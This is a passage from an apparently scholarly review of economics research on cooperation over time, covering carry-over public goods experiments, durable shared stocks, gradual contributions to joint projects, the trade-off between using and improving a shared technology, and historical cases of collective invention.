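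The reason is that destroyed tokens can no longer grow. Suppose a player pays one token in round 1 to take three away from a free-rider. In the standard game, the group loses four tokens, and everyone gets a fresh endowment in the next round. In the carry-over game, those four tokens would have grown to 154 by the end of round 10 if the group had contributed everything from then on, or to 17 if it had contributed a more realistic 35 per cent. Punishing in round 10 costs the group only four tokens, but it can't deter free-riding because no rounds remain.

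Punishment can still leave a group richer if it raises contributions enough, and in some groups it apparently did. The richest ten-round group could punish, and mean wealth after ten rounds was higher with punishment than without, though the difference could easily be due to chance. After fifteen rounds, mean wealth with punishment was only about half what it was without, but a test that ranks the groups, and so gives less weight to a few very rich ones, found no clear difference. Overall, punishment made very bad outcomes more common without making groups richer on average.

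Free-riders also become rich, and rich players can punish others using a small share of their wealth. Suppose one player keeps everything for five rounds while the other three contribute everything. The free-rider then has about 164 tokens and each contributor about 36. The free-rider can remove all of a contributor's tokens by spending 12, around 7 per cent of their own wealth. A contributor who spends everything can remove only 108 of the free-rider's 164 tokens. In the standard game, the free-rider's gain from keeping tokens would be just as visible, but everyone would start the next round with the same number of tokens.

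Gächter and colleagues find some evidence that this matters. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all members have the same wealth and 1 if one member has everything. In the more unequal half of the ten-round groups, low contributors punished higher contributors more than the reverse (an average of 1.5 tokens against 1.1). In the more equal half, high contributors did most of the punishing. The pattern was weaker in the fifteen-round games, where high contributors did more of the punishing even in the unequal groups.

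With punishment, early inequality was also associated with ending up poor. The groups that ended up poor had an average Gini coefficient of 0.27 in round 2, compared with 0.11 for the groups that ended up rich. Without punishment, rich and poor groups had started out equally unequal. Early inequality therefore seems to do harm mainly when people can punish each other.

Poor groups did most of their punishing at the beginning, when it was most expensive, while punishment in rich groups peaked one round before the end. Some players may have tolerated free-riding while the group was growing and punished it later.

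Rockenbach and Wolff found something similar in a twenty-round carry-over game with 72 participants in Erfurt, where groups with and without punishment ended up about equally rich. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, slightly more than in Maastricht. Everyone also received two extra tokens per round, so a player who had lost everything could start again.

Groups that contributed more in the first round were richer at the end, but only in games without punishment. When players could punish, final wealth seemed to depend on whether those punished retaliated. Groups in which somebody retaliated in round 2 or 3 tended to end up poorer, and retaliation was more common where all the high contributors had punished in round 1. In the other groups, players who lost tokens to punishment raised their contributions about three times as much. Rockenbach and Wolff conclude that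 groups need a shared understanding of when to punish. That is plausible, but only nine groups could punish, and the link between retaliation and final wealth is not quite statistically significant.

Their design also weakened the incentive to grow. To avoid paying out enormous sums, they converted tokens into euros by raising the number of tokens to the power 2/7. Tokens still compound, by 60 per cent a round if everyone contributes everything, but doubling one's tokens raises one's pay by only about 22 per cent. Gächter and colleagues describe the conversion as effectively eliminating exponential growth, though it compresses only the payments. The 20 starting tokens were worth €2.35, and the maximum of roughly 400,000 was worth about €40.

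The small-doubt argument relies on a small chance of an enormous gain. If the gain is enormous in tokens but modest in money, a player needs a better chance of getting it. But no experimenter can let tokens compound for many rounds at a meaningful exchange rate. At Maastricht's rate of 5 cents per token, a player in a group that contributed everything for twenty rounds would have earned over €3,000.

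### Luck and redistribution

In these experiments everyone started with the same amount, so players became unequal only through their own choices. Cartwright and colleagues added inequality that came from luck. They had 648 participants in Wuhan play the game for fifteen rounds. In some groups each player started with 30 tokens, while in others two players started with 20 and two with 40.

In theory, a single round of full cooperation removes the difference between lucky and unlucky players. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 120 tokens becomes 180 and everyone receives 45. If nobody contributes, the lucky players stay twice as rich as the unlucky ones to the end. In the experiment, lucky and unlucky players contributed similar shares of their tokens, and starting inequality on its own had no clear effect on contributions.

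Cartwright and colleagues also tested taxes. In some groups, the computer took half of everyone's tokens after each round and divided the proceeds equally. A kept token then leaves its owner with half a token plus a quarter of the other half, or 0.625. A contributed token still brings its owner 0.375, because all four players receive the same amount from it. Free-riding therefore gains a player 0.25 per token in that round, compared with 0.625 without the tax. Because this is still a gain, zero contributions remain the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

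A higher tax seems to prolong cooperation among players who think the others may be conditional cooperators, although Cartwright and colleagues conclude the opposite from their model. Their algebra gives the number of remaining rounds at which a selfish player is indifferent between contributing and keeping everything. The tax reduces that number, so players should be willing to contribute until closer to the end. In a ten-round game, a 50 per cent tax lowers the chance of conditional cooperators needed for cooperation from 2.7 to about 1.1 per cent.

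The experimental results are inconclusive. On average, players contributed about the same share of their tokens under the constant 50 per cent tax (44 per cent) as without any tax (42 per cent). In groups that started unequal, players finished with an average of 2,962 tokens under the tax and 1,544 without it. In groups that started equal, the tax seemed to reduce wealth, but that difference may be due to chance.

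The benefit for unequal groups is statistically significant in the paper's regressions, but these treat the four members of a group as independent, even though their wealth rises and falls together. Only 18 taxed groups and 24 untaxed ones started unequal, and outcomes compound for fifteen rounds, so a few very successful groups could account for much of the gap in final wealth.

The tax was more reliable at preventing groups from ending up both poor and unequal. Of the 42 groups without a tax, 17 finished with wealth below the median for all groups and inequality above it. None of the 36 groups under the constant tax did. This is partly arithmetic, since a tax that halves the gap between any two players every round will keep inequality low whatever they contribute.

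Other groups voted on the tax every three rounds, choosing between 0, 10, 25 and 50 per cent, and the computer picked one member's vote at random. Support for the 50 per cent rate rose from 17 per cent of votes at the start to 55 per cent in round 13. People who voted for it contributed 46 per cent of their tokens, while those who voted for lower rates or none contributed between 22 and 29 per cent. Players probably learned something about each other from the votes, because they contributed more when their partners had voted for high taxes, even after the researchers accounted for the rate that applied. Yet these groups contributed less overall than groups with no tax. A vote for a low tax may have discouraged people who would otherwise have cooperated.

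### Do rising contributions mean rising cooperation?

Gächter and colleagues report that contributions rose over time even without punishment, whereas they decline in standard games. The number of tokens people contributed did rise, but the share of their tokens that they contributed fell. These two measures can move in opposite directions when earnings carry over, but not in the standard game, where everyone has 20 tokens in every round.

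A group that has 100 tokens and contributes 35 of them ends the round with 117.5. If it contributes 30 per cent in the next round, it puts in slightly more than 35 tokens, so its contributions have risen although its members have become less generous. A group that contributed 35 per cent every round would quadruple its contributions over nine rounds. Total contributions should therefore rise in any group that keeps contributing a reasonable share, and the rise is weak evidence that people are becoming more cooperative.

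The number of tokens contributed still matters. A player who contributes 20 out of 20 tokens gives up 12.5 in that round compared with keeping them, while a player who contributes 100 out of 300 gives up 62.5. The second player contributes a smaller share but sacrifices more money. If people keep contributing the same share as they get richer, they are resisting a growing temptation, which a measure based only on shares would not show.

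Shares also raise a problem of weighting, which Gaechter and colleagues mention in the 2014 version. If one player contributes 1 token out of 1 and another contributes 400 out of 700, the average share is 79 per cent when both players count equally, but 57 per cent when all the tokens contributed are divided by all the tokens held. The gap can become large when some players are many times richer than others, and researchers face the same choice of weighting when language models play the game.

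The share of their tokens that players contribute is the better measure for comparison with standard games, because it removes the effect of growth on how much they can give. By that measure, cooperation declined in Wuhan too. Without a tax, players there contributed 52 per cent of their tokens in the first seven rounds and 37 per cent in the last eight, while their average wealth rose from 30 tokens to more than 1,500.

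## When contributions build a lasting shared stock

In the carry-over game, each player owns their share of the gains from cooperation. A shared stock, such as a road or a public archive, belongs to the whole group, including people who never helped build it.

A lasting stock gives people a second reason to free-ride. Most of the benefit of a contribution still goes to others, and those others may also contribute less later. If one farmer clears half of a shared irrigation canal in spring, the other farmers have less to clear in summer and may stay at home, in which case the first farmer's work has partly replaced theirs.

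### How large the stock becomes

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, develop the model of a durable public good that they had introduced in 2012. In every round, each player receives the same income and divides it between private consumption and investment in the stock. Between rounds, a fraction d of the stock wears out, so

stock this round = (1 − d) × stock last round + total investment this round.

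A player's payoff in a round is their own consumption plus a benefit that rises with the stock, though each additional unit adds less than the one before. The analysis covers Markov equilibria, in which players base their choices only on the current size of the stock. In most of these, the stock settles at a steady state, a size at which new investment exactly replaces what wears out.

The numbers from a later experiment by the same economists show what determines this size. Three players have a discount factor of 0.75, a stock of g gives each of them 4√g per round, and nothing wears out. A benefit that recurs in every round is then worth four times as much as the same benefit in a single round. A unit of stock costs one unit of consumption, and whether it is worth adding depends on who counts the benefits and how long the unit stays:

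- The group as a whole should build a stock of 576. At that size, another unit brings each player 1/12 per round. Over all rounds and all three players, this adds up to 1, exactly what the unit costs.
- If nobody can take anything out, a selfish player counts only their own benefit from another unit and stops investing at 64. A person living alone would build the same amount.
- If each player can take out up to a third of the stock, an extra unit doesn't last. In the next round, the players bring the stock back to its usual size, and each consumes a third of the extra unit. The investor gets one round of benefits plus a third of a unit later, which is worth 0.25 today. This covers the cost only up to a stock of about 7.

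Nobody withdraws anything in the last case. The stock rises to 7 in the first round and stays there, because each player expects the others to consume any further additions. Irreversibility makes such withdrawals impossible, so players are willing to invest more.

When players can withdraw, 7 is only one of many possible steady states. Battaglini and colleagues find a continuum of them, which in this example runs from 7 to 64. They differ in how players expect the others to react to an extra unit. If players expect the others to consume it, they invest little, and if they expect the others to leave it in place, they invest more. Either expectation can be correct in equilibrium. (The stock can also overshoot and undershoot its final size, or go round in a cycle for ever.)

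Preventing agents from withdrawing their contributions rules out most of the pessimistic expectations. As the depreciation rate approaches zero, the only remaining steady state is the highest of those possible with withdrawals.

Even the highest steady state can fall well short of the efficient stock. Battaglini and colleagues show that, at any positive rate of depreciation, it approaches the efficient stock as players become more patient. If 10 per cent of the stock wears out each round, their formulas imply that the three players reach at most 16 per cent of the efficient stock with a discount factor of 0.75, 71 per cent with 0.99 and 96 per cent with 0.999. If nothing wears out, the players stop at a ninth of the efficient stock however patient they are. The stock therefore gets close to the efficient level only if players discount the future slowly compared with how fast the stock wears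 out.

Wear can help sustain cooperation because a stock that wears out needs constant upkeep. In the best equilibria, if one player neglects the upkeep, the stock shrinks, and the others respond to the smaller stock by investing less.

### Withdrawals as a punishment

Players who also respond to past behaviour can do better, and irreversibility may have the opposite effect on them. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain efficient investment if withdrawals are possible. They invest what is best for the group, and if anyone fails to, they run the stock down to the lowest steady state and keep it there. In the three-player example, this threat can support a stock of 520, close to the efficient 576.

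When nobody can withdraw, the players lose this threat. They can punish a free-rider only by no longer adding to the stock, and the free-rider still benefits from what they have already built. In this case, no subgame perfect equilibrium follows the efficient path exactly, whatever the discount factor.

Making contributions irreversible thus protects investors from each other, but it also shields free-riders from punishment. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, because predicted investment is higher without withdrawals in the Markov equilibrium, but at least as high with withdrawals in the best subgame perfect equilibrium.

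### What people built

Battaglini and colleagues tested these predictions with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia. Each student played the game ten times, in groups of three or five that changed between games. Each player received 20 units of income per round in groups of three and 16 in groups of five. After each round, the experimenters rolled a die to decide whether the game would continue, with a 0.75 probability that it would. In half the sessions, players could withdraw their share of the stock.

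| | Median stock around round 10 | Markov prediction for round 10 | Most the group could have built or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, withdrawals | 16 | 7 | 576 |
| 5 players, withdrawals | 26 | 6 | 800 |
| 3 players, no withdrawals | 306 | 44 | 576 |
| 5 players, no withdrawals | 350 | 42 | 800 |

Groups built a far larger shared stock when nobody could withdraw from it, as the Markov equilibrium predicts. When members could make withdrawals, the stock ended up close to the level that equilibrium predicts, although groups could in theory have used the threat of withdrawals to sustain a much larger one.

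The Markov equilibrium was a poor predictor of how much groups would build when players could not withdraw. In the first round, the median player invested between 10 and 15 units, while the prediction was less than 4. Players who could withdraw corrected this later, and 28 or 36 per cent of all their decisions were withdrawals, depending on group size. In the other groups, players could not take back their early investments, so part of the gap between 306 and 44 comes from generosity or mistakes.

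That can't be the whole explanation, because these groups kept investing. Their stock had passed 64 by the end of round 2, and beyond that point a contributor gets back less than they put in. They also built larger stocks in later games than in earlier ones, so inexperience doesn't seem to be why they kept investing.

Players responded to each other as well as to the stock. They invested more after rounds in which their group had invested more on average, and less after rounds in which its members had invested very different amounts. The researchers classified 79 per cent of the players as conditional cooperators when nobody could withdraw, but only 27 per cent when they could. The researchers have no good explanation for this difference. One possibility is that people find it harder to reward and punish each other when a low investment might also be an attempt to reduce the stock.

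Battaglini and colleagues ran a single-round version to check how much this mattered when withdrawals were possible. They paid players as if the game would continue in the Markov equilibrium, so players had the same reasons to invest but no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone. For 11 of the 16 combinations of group size and starting stock, investment did not differ significantly from the full game. In the other five, players invested more in the full game.

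### Why a larger stock can weaken cooperation

Like the village that builds more road every year, a group can accumulate a great deal without its returns growing. In the three-player example without withdrawals, another unit of stock is worth the following over all future rounds:

| Stock so far | Value of another unit to its contributor | Value to all three players |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
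| 64 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 144 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 576 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Everyone is better off with 144 units than with 16, but there is less reason to add another. At first, a selfish player would invest even if no one else did. Past 64 units, the players face a social dilemma, and the group loses less from free-riding as the stock grows. So past cooperation has made the players richer but reduced what further cooperation can yield, which is the opposite of growing returns.

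The incentives look very different if the benefit steepens. The first half of a bridge is useless until somebody builds the second. The closer the bridge is to completion, the less work stands between the group and the whole benefit, so each unit of work becomes more valuable. Georgiadis and Powell (2019) give open-source software and fundraising campaigns as examples of projects that can work this way. Many real projects combine both shapes. For instance, a database may be useless until it covers most of a field, then very useful, and then hardly improve with further entries. (If people must stop using a technology in order to improve it, the cost of contributing changes as well.)

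### Building in small steps

When nobody can undo a contribution, partners have a reason to contribute gradually. If two partners agree to do all the work at once, each would gain by waiting for the other to do their half and then doing nothing. If they proceed in steps, each can make the next step depend on what the other has just done. Thomas Schelling described this logic in 1960.

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In one example with a discount factor of 0.8, each player's payoff per round is the other's level minus half the square of their own. If both chose the same level, they would do best at 1. In the best symmetric equilibrium, they start at 0.4, then move to 0.5 and 0.56, and approach 0.8 without reaching it.

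They stop short of 1 because the last steps are worth too little. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 together would bring each player only 0.00015 more per round, but a player who let the other go first would save 0.00985. With so little progress left to make, the prospect of future gains can't outweigh that saving. Lockwood and Thomas show that this happens whenever payoffs change smoothly near the efficient level. If the benefit rises in a straight line until the project is complete, sufficiently patient players can get as close to completion as they like.

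### A project for two

A small example shows how the steps depend on one another and what a payoff at completion adds. Two players can each contribute up to 50 tokens to a project, for a total of 100. Each token contributed is worth 0.6 to each player over the life of the project. A contributor therefore loses 0.4 on each token, while the two players together gain 0.2.

If the players don't know when the project will end, each contribution can induce the partner's next one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a token that the partner will contribute next round is worth 0.54 today. This offsets the 0.4 lost on a token contributed now, as long as the partner's next contribution is at least 74 per cent as large as the current one. In the best symmetric equilibrium, each player contributes about 13 tokens, then 9.6, then 7.1 and so on. After ten rounds each has contributed 47.5 tokens, and they never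 quite finish the project.

If they know which round is last, the arrangement collapses, and backward induction leads to a project that never starts.

Now suppose each player also receives a bonus of 5 when the project reaches 100 tokens. For simplicity, there are three rounds and the players don't discount the future. If either contributes less than planned in a round, both stop contributing. The bonus is too small to make the players contribute everything at once, because a player who contributes 50 tokens loses 20 on them. But it is larger than the loss on a small last contribution, and expecting that contribution can give both players a reason to make the earlier ones.

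| Round | Tokens from each player | Cost of contributing them | What a player would lose later by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.8 | 5.0 (the bonus) |

In round 3, a player gives up 4.8 to get the bonus of 5. A player who held back in round 2 would lose the partner's 12 tokens, worth 7.2, and the 0.2 gain from finishing. The same calculation favors contributing in round 1. Each player gains a net 15, and only a third of that is the bonus.

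The threat to stop is credible because, after a lapse, neither player could profitably finish the project alone. For the same reason, two players who expect nothing from each other will never start.

*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), by Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews, develops this argument for larger groups. If the players are patient, have similar preferences and have enough rounds, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. In some of these, the time to completion shrinks towards zero as the rounds become shorter. In laboratory experiments, people give more when they can contribute over several rounds, but the bonus at completion is not always the reason.

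The rules for making contributions also matter. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry model two partners who take turns contributing and cannot recover what they put in, whether or not the project succeeds. The game has only one subgame perfect outcome, and the partners may abandon a project that would have benefited them both. If they instead pledge contributions and pay only if the pledges cover the full cost, the outcome is efficient. Many fundraising campaigns use a similar rule.

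### Effort near the finish

When the only payoff comes at the end, people also have more reason to work as the end approaches. If a project pays 100 on completion and the discount factor is 0.9, finishing one round sooner is worth 10 when completion is one round away, but only 3.9 when it is ten rounds away.

Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, builds this into a model where progress is partly random and each extra hour of effort is more burdensome than the last. In the Markov equilibrium, every team member works harder as the project nears completion. One member's work brings the end closer, which encourages the others to do more later. In the irrigation example, the farmer's early work had the opposite effect.

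Adding members to a team makes it more tempting to leave the work to others, but when contributions build up, it also brings the reward closer. Georgiadis finds that members of a larger team work harder than those of a smaller one while the project is far from completion, but less hard near the end. A manager may therefore do best to start with a large team and reduce it over time.

Stronger incentives near completion don't help a group that never gets that far. *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* compares groups that coordinate their work with groups whose members each pursue their own interest. The self-interested groups give up on large projects that would have been worth completing, and take too long to finish the projects they complete.

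People may also not know how much work remains. Külpmann (2025) finds that a team's behaviour then depends on whether the next bit of effort becomes more or less likely to finish the project as effort accumulates. If it becomes more likely, past work makes the next contribution more promising, much as it does when people know how much work is left. If it becomes less likely, each unsuccessful effort gives the team reason to think that the end is still far off.

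### When patience guarantees cooperation

Prajit Dutta's folk theorem for stochastic games (1995) extends the ordinary folk theorem to games whose state changes over time. Patient players can still sustain a wide range of long-run average payoffs, but only under additional conditions.

The theorem assumes that every player observes the state and what the others do. It also assumes that, in the long run, the starting state doesn't affect the average payoffs the group can achieve or the lowest average payoff the others can force on a player. Like the ordinary folk theorem for larger groups, it also requires payoffs that let the group reward those who punish.

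A stock that players can run down and rebuild can meet these conditions. Research on learning often uses two-state games in which players can always move back and forth, and these can meet the conditions too. A permanent stock does not meet them, because once a group has built 500 units that nobody can remove, no punishment can push its members' payoffs back down to what they were with no stock.

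The theorem then guarantees nothing, but patient players may still do well. Lockwood and Thomas show that their two players' payoffs approach the efficient level as the discount factor approaches 1, both when benefits are smooth and when they rise linearly to a limit. They also give an example in which patience doesn't help. Each player benefits only from the other's contributions, and the benefit jumps when the other reaches the full amount. A player who takes the last step loses by it, because the jump benefits only the partner, who then has nothing left to offer in return. Neither player ever takes that step, and even extremely patient players get only a third of the payoff they could have had.

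## When the shared stock is a technology that improves

People often have to stop using a technology to improve it, whereas drivers can use a road while a crew extends it. The better the technology gets, the more people give up by stopping. Curello studies how this trade-off affects cooperation when discoveries come at random and in uneven sizes and partners can't see how hard the others are trying, as is common in innovation. For example, the economist Paul Geroski noted in 1995 that firms in joint research ventures may assign their less talented researchers to the common project.

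### Using and improving

Suppose four labs share a technology, such as a method of making a new material. A lab that only uses the technology earns an amount per year equal to the technology's quality, which starts at zero. Each lab can instead spend some of its time improving the technology, but it earns nothing during that time. A lab that spent all its time on improvement would find an innovation about once every twenty years. Innovations raise the quality for all four labs, by 10 on average, though small ones are common and very large ones are rare. The labs see the size of every innovation and who found it, but not how the others spend their time. The technology becomes obsolete at an unpredictable time, after ten years on average, which has the same effect as discounting future earnings.

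In Curello's notation, the quality is the stock x, and aᵢ is the share of time that lab i spends on improving it. Lab i earns (1 − aᵢ)x per unit of time and finds innovations of average size μ at rate λaᵢ. Curello measures time in units that make the discount rate 1. Here that unit is ten years, so λ is 0.5 and μ is 10. This is the simplest, linear version of the model. In the general version, the benefits of quality can level off, but a lab still gives up more for the same effort as the technology gets better.

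A lab that had the technology to itself would compare a year of improving it with a year of using it. Improving gives a 1 in 20 chance of an innovation worth an average of 10 per year for about ten years, so the expected gain is 5. Using the technology earns its quality, x, so the lab should stop improving once x reaches 5. A planner acting for all four labs would count the gain four times and continue until x reaches 20. In general, a lone agent stops at λμ and a planner for n agents at nλμ.

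Left to themselves, the four labs also stop at 5, and Curello proves that no equilibrium can keep them working beyond that quality. Just below the highest quality at which any lab still works in some equilibrium, the next innovation will almost certainly end all further work, so a lab can't work now in the hope that the others will work later. It has only the reasons to work that a lone lab would have, and a lone lab stops at 5.

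The table shows what happens on the way there if all four labs behave alike. Each payoff is the constant yearly income that a lab would value as much as its actual prospects.

| Quality of the technology | Time each lab spends improving it | Payoff in equilibrium | Best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 100% | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 18% | 6.1 | 11.7 |
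| 5 | 0% | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 0% | 8.0 | 13.4 |

The last column fits Curello's first proposition. The best possible payoff rises with quality, while the part of it that comes from future improvements shrinks, from 10.3 at the start to 5.4 at a quality of 8. The second proposition gives the limit on effort, which here reaches zero at a quality of 5. The payoffs in equilibrium are much lower than the best possible ones, and they don't rise steadily with quality, since labs at quality 2 are better off than labs at quality 8.

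Making the labs more patient doesn't close the gap. They continue for longer, but so would the planner, and the labs always stop at a quarter of the quality that would be best for them. In this example, no equilibrium gives them more than 82 per cent of the best possible payoff. The folk theorem fails here because that limit falls to about 53 per cent as the labs become extremely patient.

A better technology makes everyone richer, but in this model it doesn't create growing returns to cooperation. A year spent improving it always brings the group an expected gain of 20, but the cost of that year rises with the technology's quality until there is no net gain. In the public goods game with a rising multiplier, by contrast, a contribution always costs one token.

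The result would also change if each innovation raised quality by a fixed percentage. The gain from improving would then rise as fast as its cost, and the labs would have no more reason to stop at a high quality than at a low one. Curello's assumptions exclude this case, and there is some evidence against it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that, in several industries, the same percentage improvement takes more and more research.

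### Why the labs can't punish free-riding

Two partners who can see each other's contributions can make each contribution depend on the previous one. The four labs can't do this, because they see only innovations. Even if all four work full-time, there is a 37 per cent chance that they find nothing in five years. A lab that has seen no innovations for that long can't tell whether its partners have been idle or unlucky.

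Curello shows that if all the labs follow the same strategy, they also can't sustain a cruder arrangement in which everyone works less after a long period without success. Beyond a quality of 5, nobody works whatever happened before, so the labs can't use their behaviour there as a reward or a punishment. Just below 5, the next innovation is almost certain to end the work, so again the labs have nothing to threaten each other with. The same reasoning applies at each lower quality, back to the start. This is a form of backward induction, with a sufficiently good technology in place of a known last round.

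This argument rules out all but one symmetric equilibrium. The remaining one is a Markov equilibrium, since effort depends only on the current quality. It would still be the only symmetric equilibrium if each innovation revealed exactly how hard everyone had worked to find it, but if the labs could watch each other's effort continuously, they could probably sustain better equilibria. Labs can also do better by taking different roles, because some asymmetric equilibria are more efficient than the symmetric one, though they still stop at 5.

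### Improvements that leave everyone worse off

At a quality of 3, each lab spends about half its time improving the technology, and the next innovation arrives after ten years on average. Suppose a small innovation raises the quality to 4. Using the technology becomes more attractive, so each lab spends only 18 per cent of its time improving it. Each lab's current earnings more than double, from about 1.5 to 3.3 a year, but the average wait for the next innovation grows to 29 years. As a result, each lab's overall payoff falls from 7.4 to 6.1.

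When the quality is 3, the 36 per cent of innovations that are smaller than 4.4 are harmful in this way. The labs still look for innovations because they can't choose the size in advance, and the average one is worth having. If all innovations were the same size, none could be harmful, since no lab would work for something that made it worse off. Curello shows that harmful innovations also require the cost of effort to rise with the quality.

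The harm depends heavily on how rare innovations are. If the labs found ten times as many innovations of a tenth the size, they would still stop at 5, but the worst fall in payoff would be less than 0.1%. The problem is therefore much more serious for groups that wait a long time for large advances than for those that make steady progress.

Adding labs beyond two doesn't help either. At a quality of 4, each lab's payoff is 6.1 whether two or forty labs share the technology. Forty labs together do about half as much work as two, because each lab relies more on the others. Sharing is still worthwhile, since a lone lab would get only about 4.7.

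A group that is ahead may also lose its lead. If one group of four labs has a technology of quality 3 and a separate group has one of quality 4, the first group has about a 74 per cent chance of making the next innovation, and most innovations are large enough to put that group ahead. Curello suggests that something similar may happen among non-profit organizations, where past success can slow new ideas. But the study Curello cites also attributes the slowdown to complacency and organizational barriers, so it is weak evidence for this mechanism.

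### Discarding small improvements

If small innovations do harm, the labs might prefer not to adopt them. Curello considers a version in which the lab that finds an innovation can discard it before anyone else learns of it.

In the example, a lab at quality 3 would discard any innovation smaller than 5.1, about 40 per cent of those it finds. Each lab would spend 57 per cent of its time improving the technology, up from 49 per cent, and its payoff would rise from 7.4 to 8.1. Labs that start from zero would get 8.6 instead of 8.0. This is more than 8.5, the most they could get in any equilibrium, symmetric or not, if they had to adopt every innovation.

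The labs work harder because they know their partners will discard improvements that would slow everyone down. They also agree on what to discard, since they all benefit equally from the technology. Curello proves that the option to discard never lowers effort or payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium. If there are enough labs and innovations vary enough in size, the symmetric equilibrium with this option also beats every equilibrium without it. Discarding is still wasteful, and a planner would adopt every innovation and reach a payoff of 10.3.

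Labs could also hide innovations instead of destroying them, as long as they couldn't secretly refine what they had hidden. In practice, a lab might want to develop a hidden improvement or use it itself, so the argument is most convincing for changes that a group must adopt together, such as a common standard.

### When good news encourages effort

In other models of shared research, good news makes people work harder. These are models of strategic experimentation, in which several people try out a method of unknown value and learn from each other's results. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris published a standard model in 1999, and Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps published another in 2005.

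Suppose the labs have a familiar method that earns 6 and a new one that is equally likely to earn 10 or nothing. A lab that tries the new method earns 1 less on average, but all the labs learn from the result, so each would rather free-ride by letting the others go first. However, if trials are only partly informative, an early success makes everyone more optimistic and the next trial more attractive. A lab may even experiment more in the hope that a success will persuade the others to join in.

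A successful trial is evidence that further trials of the same method are worthwhile. In Curello's model, the labs learn nothing from an innovation about how easy the next one will be, but they get a better technology to use in the meantime. Successes in real research often do both, and Curello points out that the effect on effort is then ambiguous.

Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2022), in *Collective Progress*, study teams that search through a series of designs in a fixed order, each slightly better or worse than the one before. Members bear a cost while they take part, and each can leave at any time with the best design found so far. They leave when the current design has fallen too far below the best one, because finding a better one would then take much more research. A member tolerates a drop of σ²/(2c), where σ² is the variance of the changes per period and c is the member's own cost per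 period.

Suppose the variance is 16 while two members search together and 8 when only one does, and that one member pays 1 per period and the other pays 2. While both search, the member who pays 1 tolerates a drop of 8 and the member who pays 2 tolerates a drop of 4. But once the member who pays 2 leaves, the other also tolerates only 4, so they leave together. Cetemen and colleagues show that chance affects when members leave, but not the order in which they do so.

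When one member's effort can replace another's, members search more slowly than would be best for the team and give up too soon. The team can't prevent this with threats, because it has no way to punish someone for leaving. Cetemen and colleagues give the example of a partnership that American carmakers and government agencies formed in 1993 to develop more efficient cars. The carmakers eventually used the joint technology in separate designs.

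Here too, progress increases what a member gives up by continuing to search, because searching delays the use of a better design. Yet progress never makes the team worse off. When progress comes in tiny steps, a group that starts behind must pass through the better group's starting point before it can get further. In the four-lab example, however, a group at quality 3 can jump straight to 15, skipping 4, where effort is low.

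### Paying the first innovator

The four labs share every innovation equally and without payment. When separate firms build on each other's inventions, the first inventor may pay for work that mainly benefits later ones. In 1991, Suzanne Scotchmer described the problem this creates for patent law. A patent that lets the first inventor charge later ones strengthens the incentive to make the first invention, but it can weaken the incentive to build on it.

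Suppose a first invention costs 30 and earns 20. It lets another firm make a second invention that costs 35 and earns 60. Together they earn 80 and cost 65, so both are worth making. But if the second firm can use the first invention for free, the first inventor would lose 10 and so never begins.

A patent that covers the second invention may not solve the problem. If the firms negotiate a licence only after the second firm has spent its 35, they might split the 60 equally. The second firm would then lose 5, so it wouldn't invest, and neither would the first. In 1995, Jerry Green and Scotchmer analyzed agreements that firms make before the second one invests. At that stage, the firms have a net gain of 25 to divide. If they split it equally, the first firm makes a profit of 2.5 and the second makes 12.5, so both inventions go ahead.

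An early agreement still leaves the first inventor with only part of the later gain. If the first invention had cost 35 instead of 30, the two inventions together would still be worth making, but the first inventor would lose 2.5. Longer patents can make up for this loss, at the expense of customers. The firms also have to find each other in time, which is difficult if the first inventor can't foresee who will build on the invention.

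A patent holder with too much power can hold back a technology, as happened with the steam engine. *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019) describes how James Watt's broad patent frustrated engineers in Cornwall who wanted to improve the engines that pumped water out of the local mines, and how fuel efficiency stagnated. After the patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers mostly stopped patenting their inventions, and from 1811 they published monthly reports on the design and performance of their engines. Efficiency then improved steadily for decades.

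### Collective invention

Robert Allen introduced the term "collective invention" in 1983 for cases like this one, where rivals freely share technical knowledge. His example was the iron industry in the Cleveland district of England, where firms told each other what they had learned about building better blast furnaces. In *Open source software development*, Nuvolari sees open-source software as a modern case.

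Such sharing often doesn't last. Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* describes how it developed in American steelmaking between 1866 and 1885 and in personal computers between 1975 and 1985. Hobbyists and new firms experimented and shared their results, and some of them later built an industry. Their network disappears if those firms start to keep their research secret.

Curello cites Meyer's work as support for the trade-off between using and improving. Early personal computers could do very little, so a hobbyist who spent an evening improving one gave up hardly anything. Once a technology is profitable, firms have more to gain from using it. In Curello's interpretation, "using" can include private research that doesn't benefit the other firms. This makes the model fit the history better, but also makes it harder to test, because a firm can then stop cooperating without doing less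 research.

Bessen and Nuvolari give another explanation, which depends on competition. Suppose it costs 10 to make a piece of cloth by hand and 6 with a new machine. As long as the new machines can't supply the whole market, hand weavers keep the price at about 10. If a firm with a machine finds a way to cut its cost to 5, its profit per piece rises from 4 to 5, and it loses nothing by telling a rival. It may also learn something useful in return.

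Once machines have replaced the hand weavers, competition pushes the price down to 6. A firm that cuts its cost to 5 can now earn 1 by keeping the method secret. If it shares the method, the price falls to 5 and the profit disappears.

Bessen and Nuvolari compare this explanation with three cases from the nineteenth century:

| | American power looms | American Bessemer steel | Cornish steam engines |
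|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of sharing | 1817–1833 | 1867–1877 | 1811–1870 |
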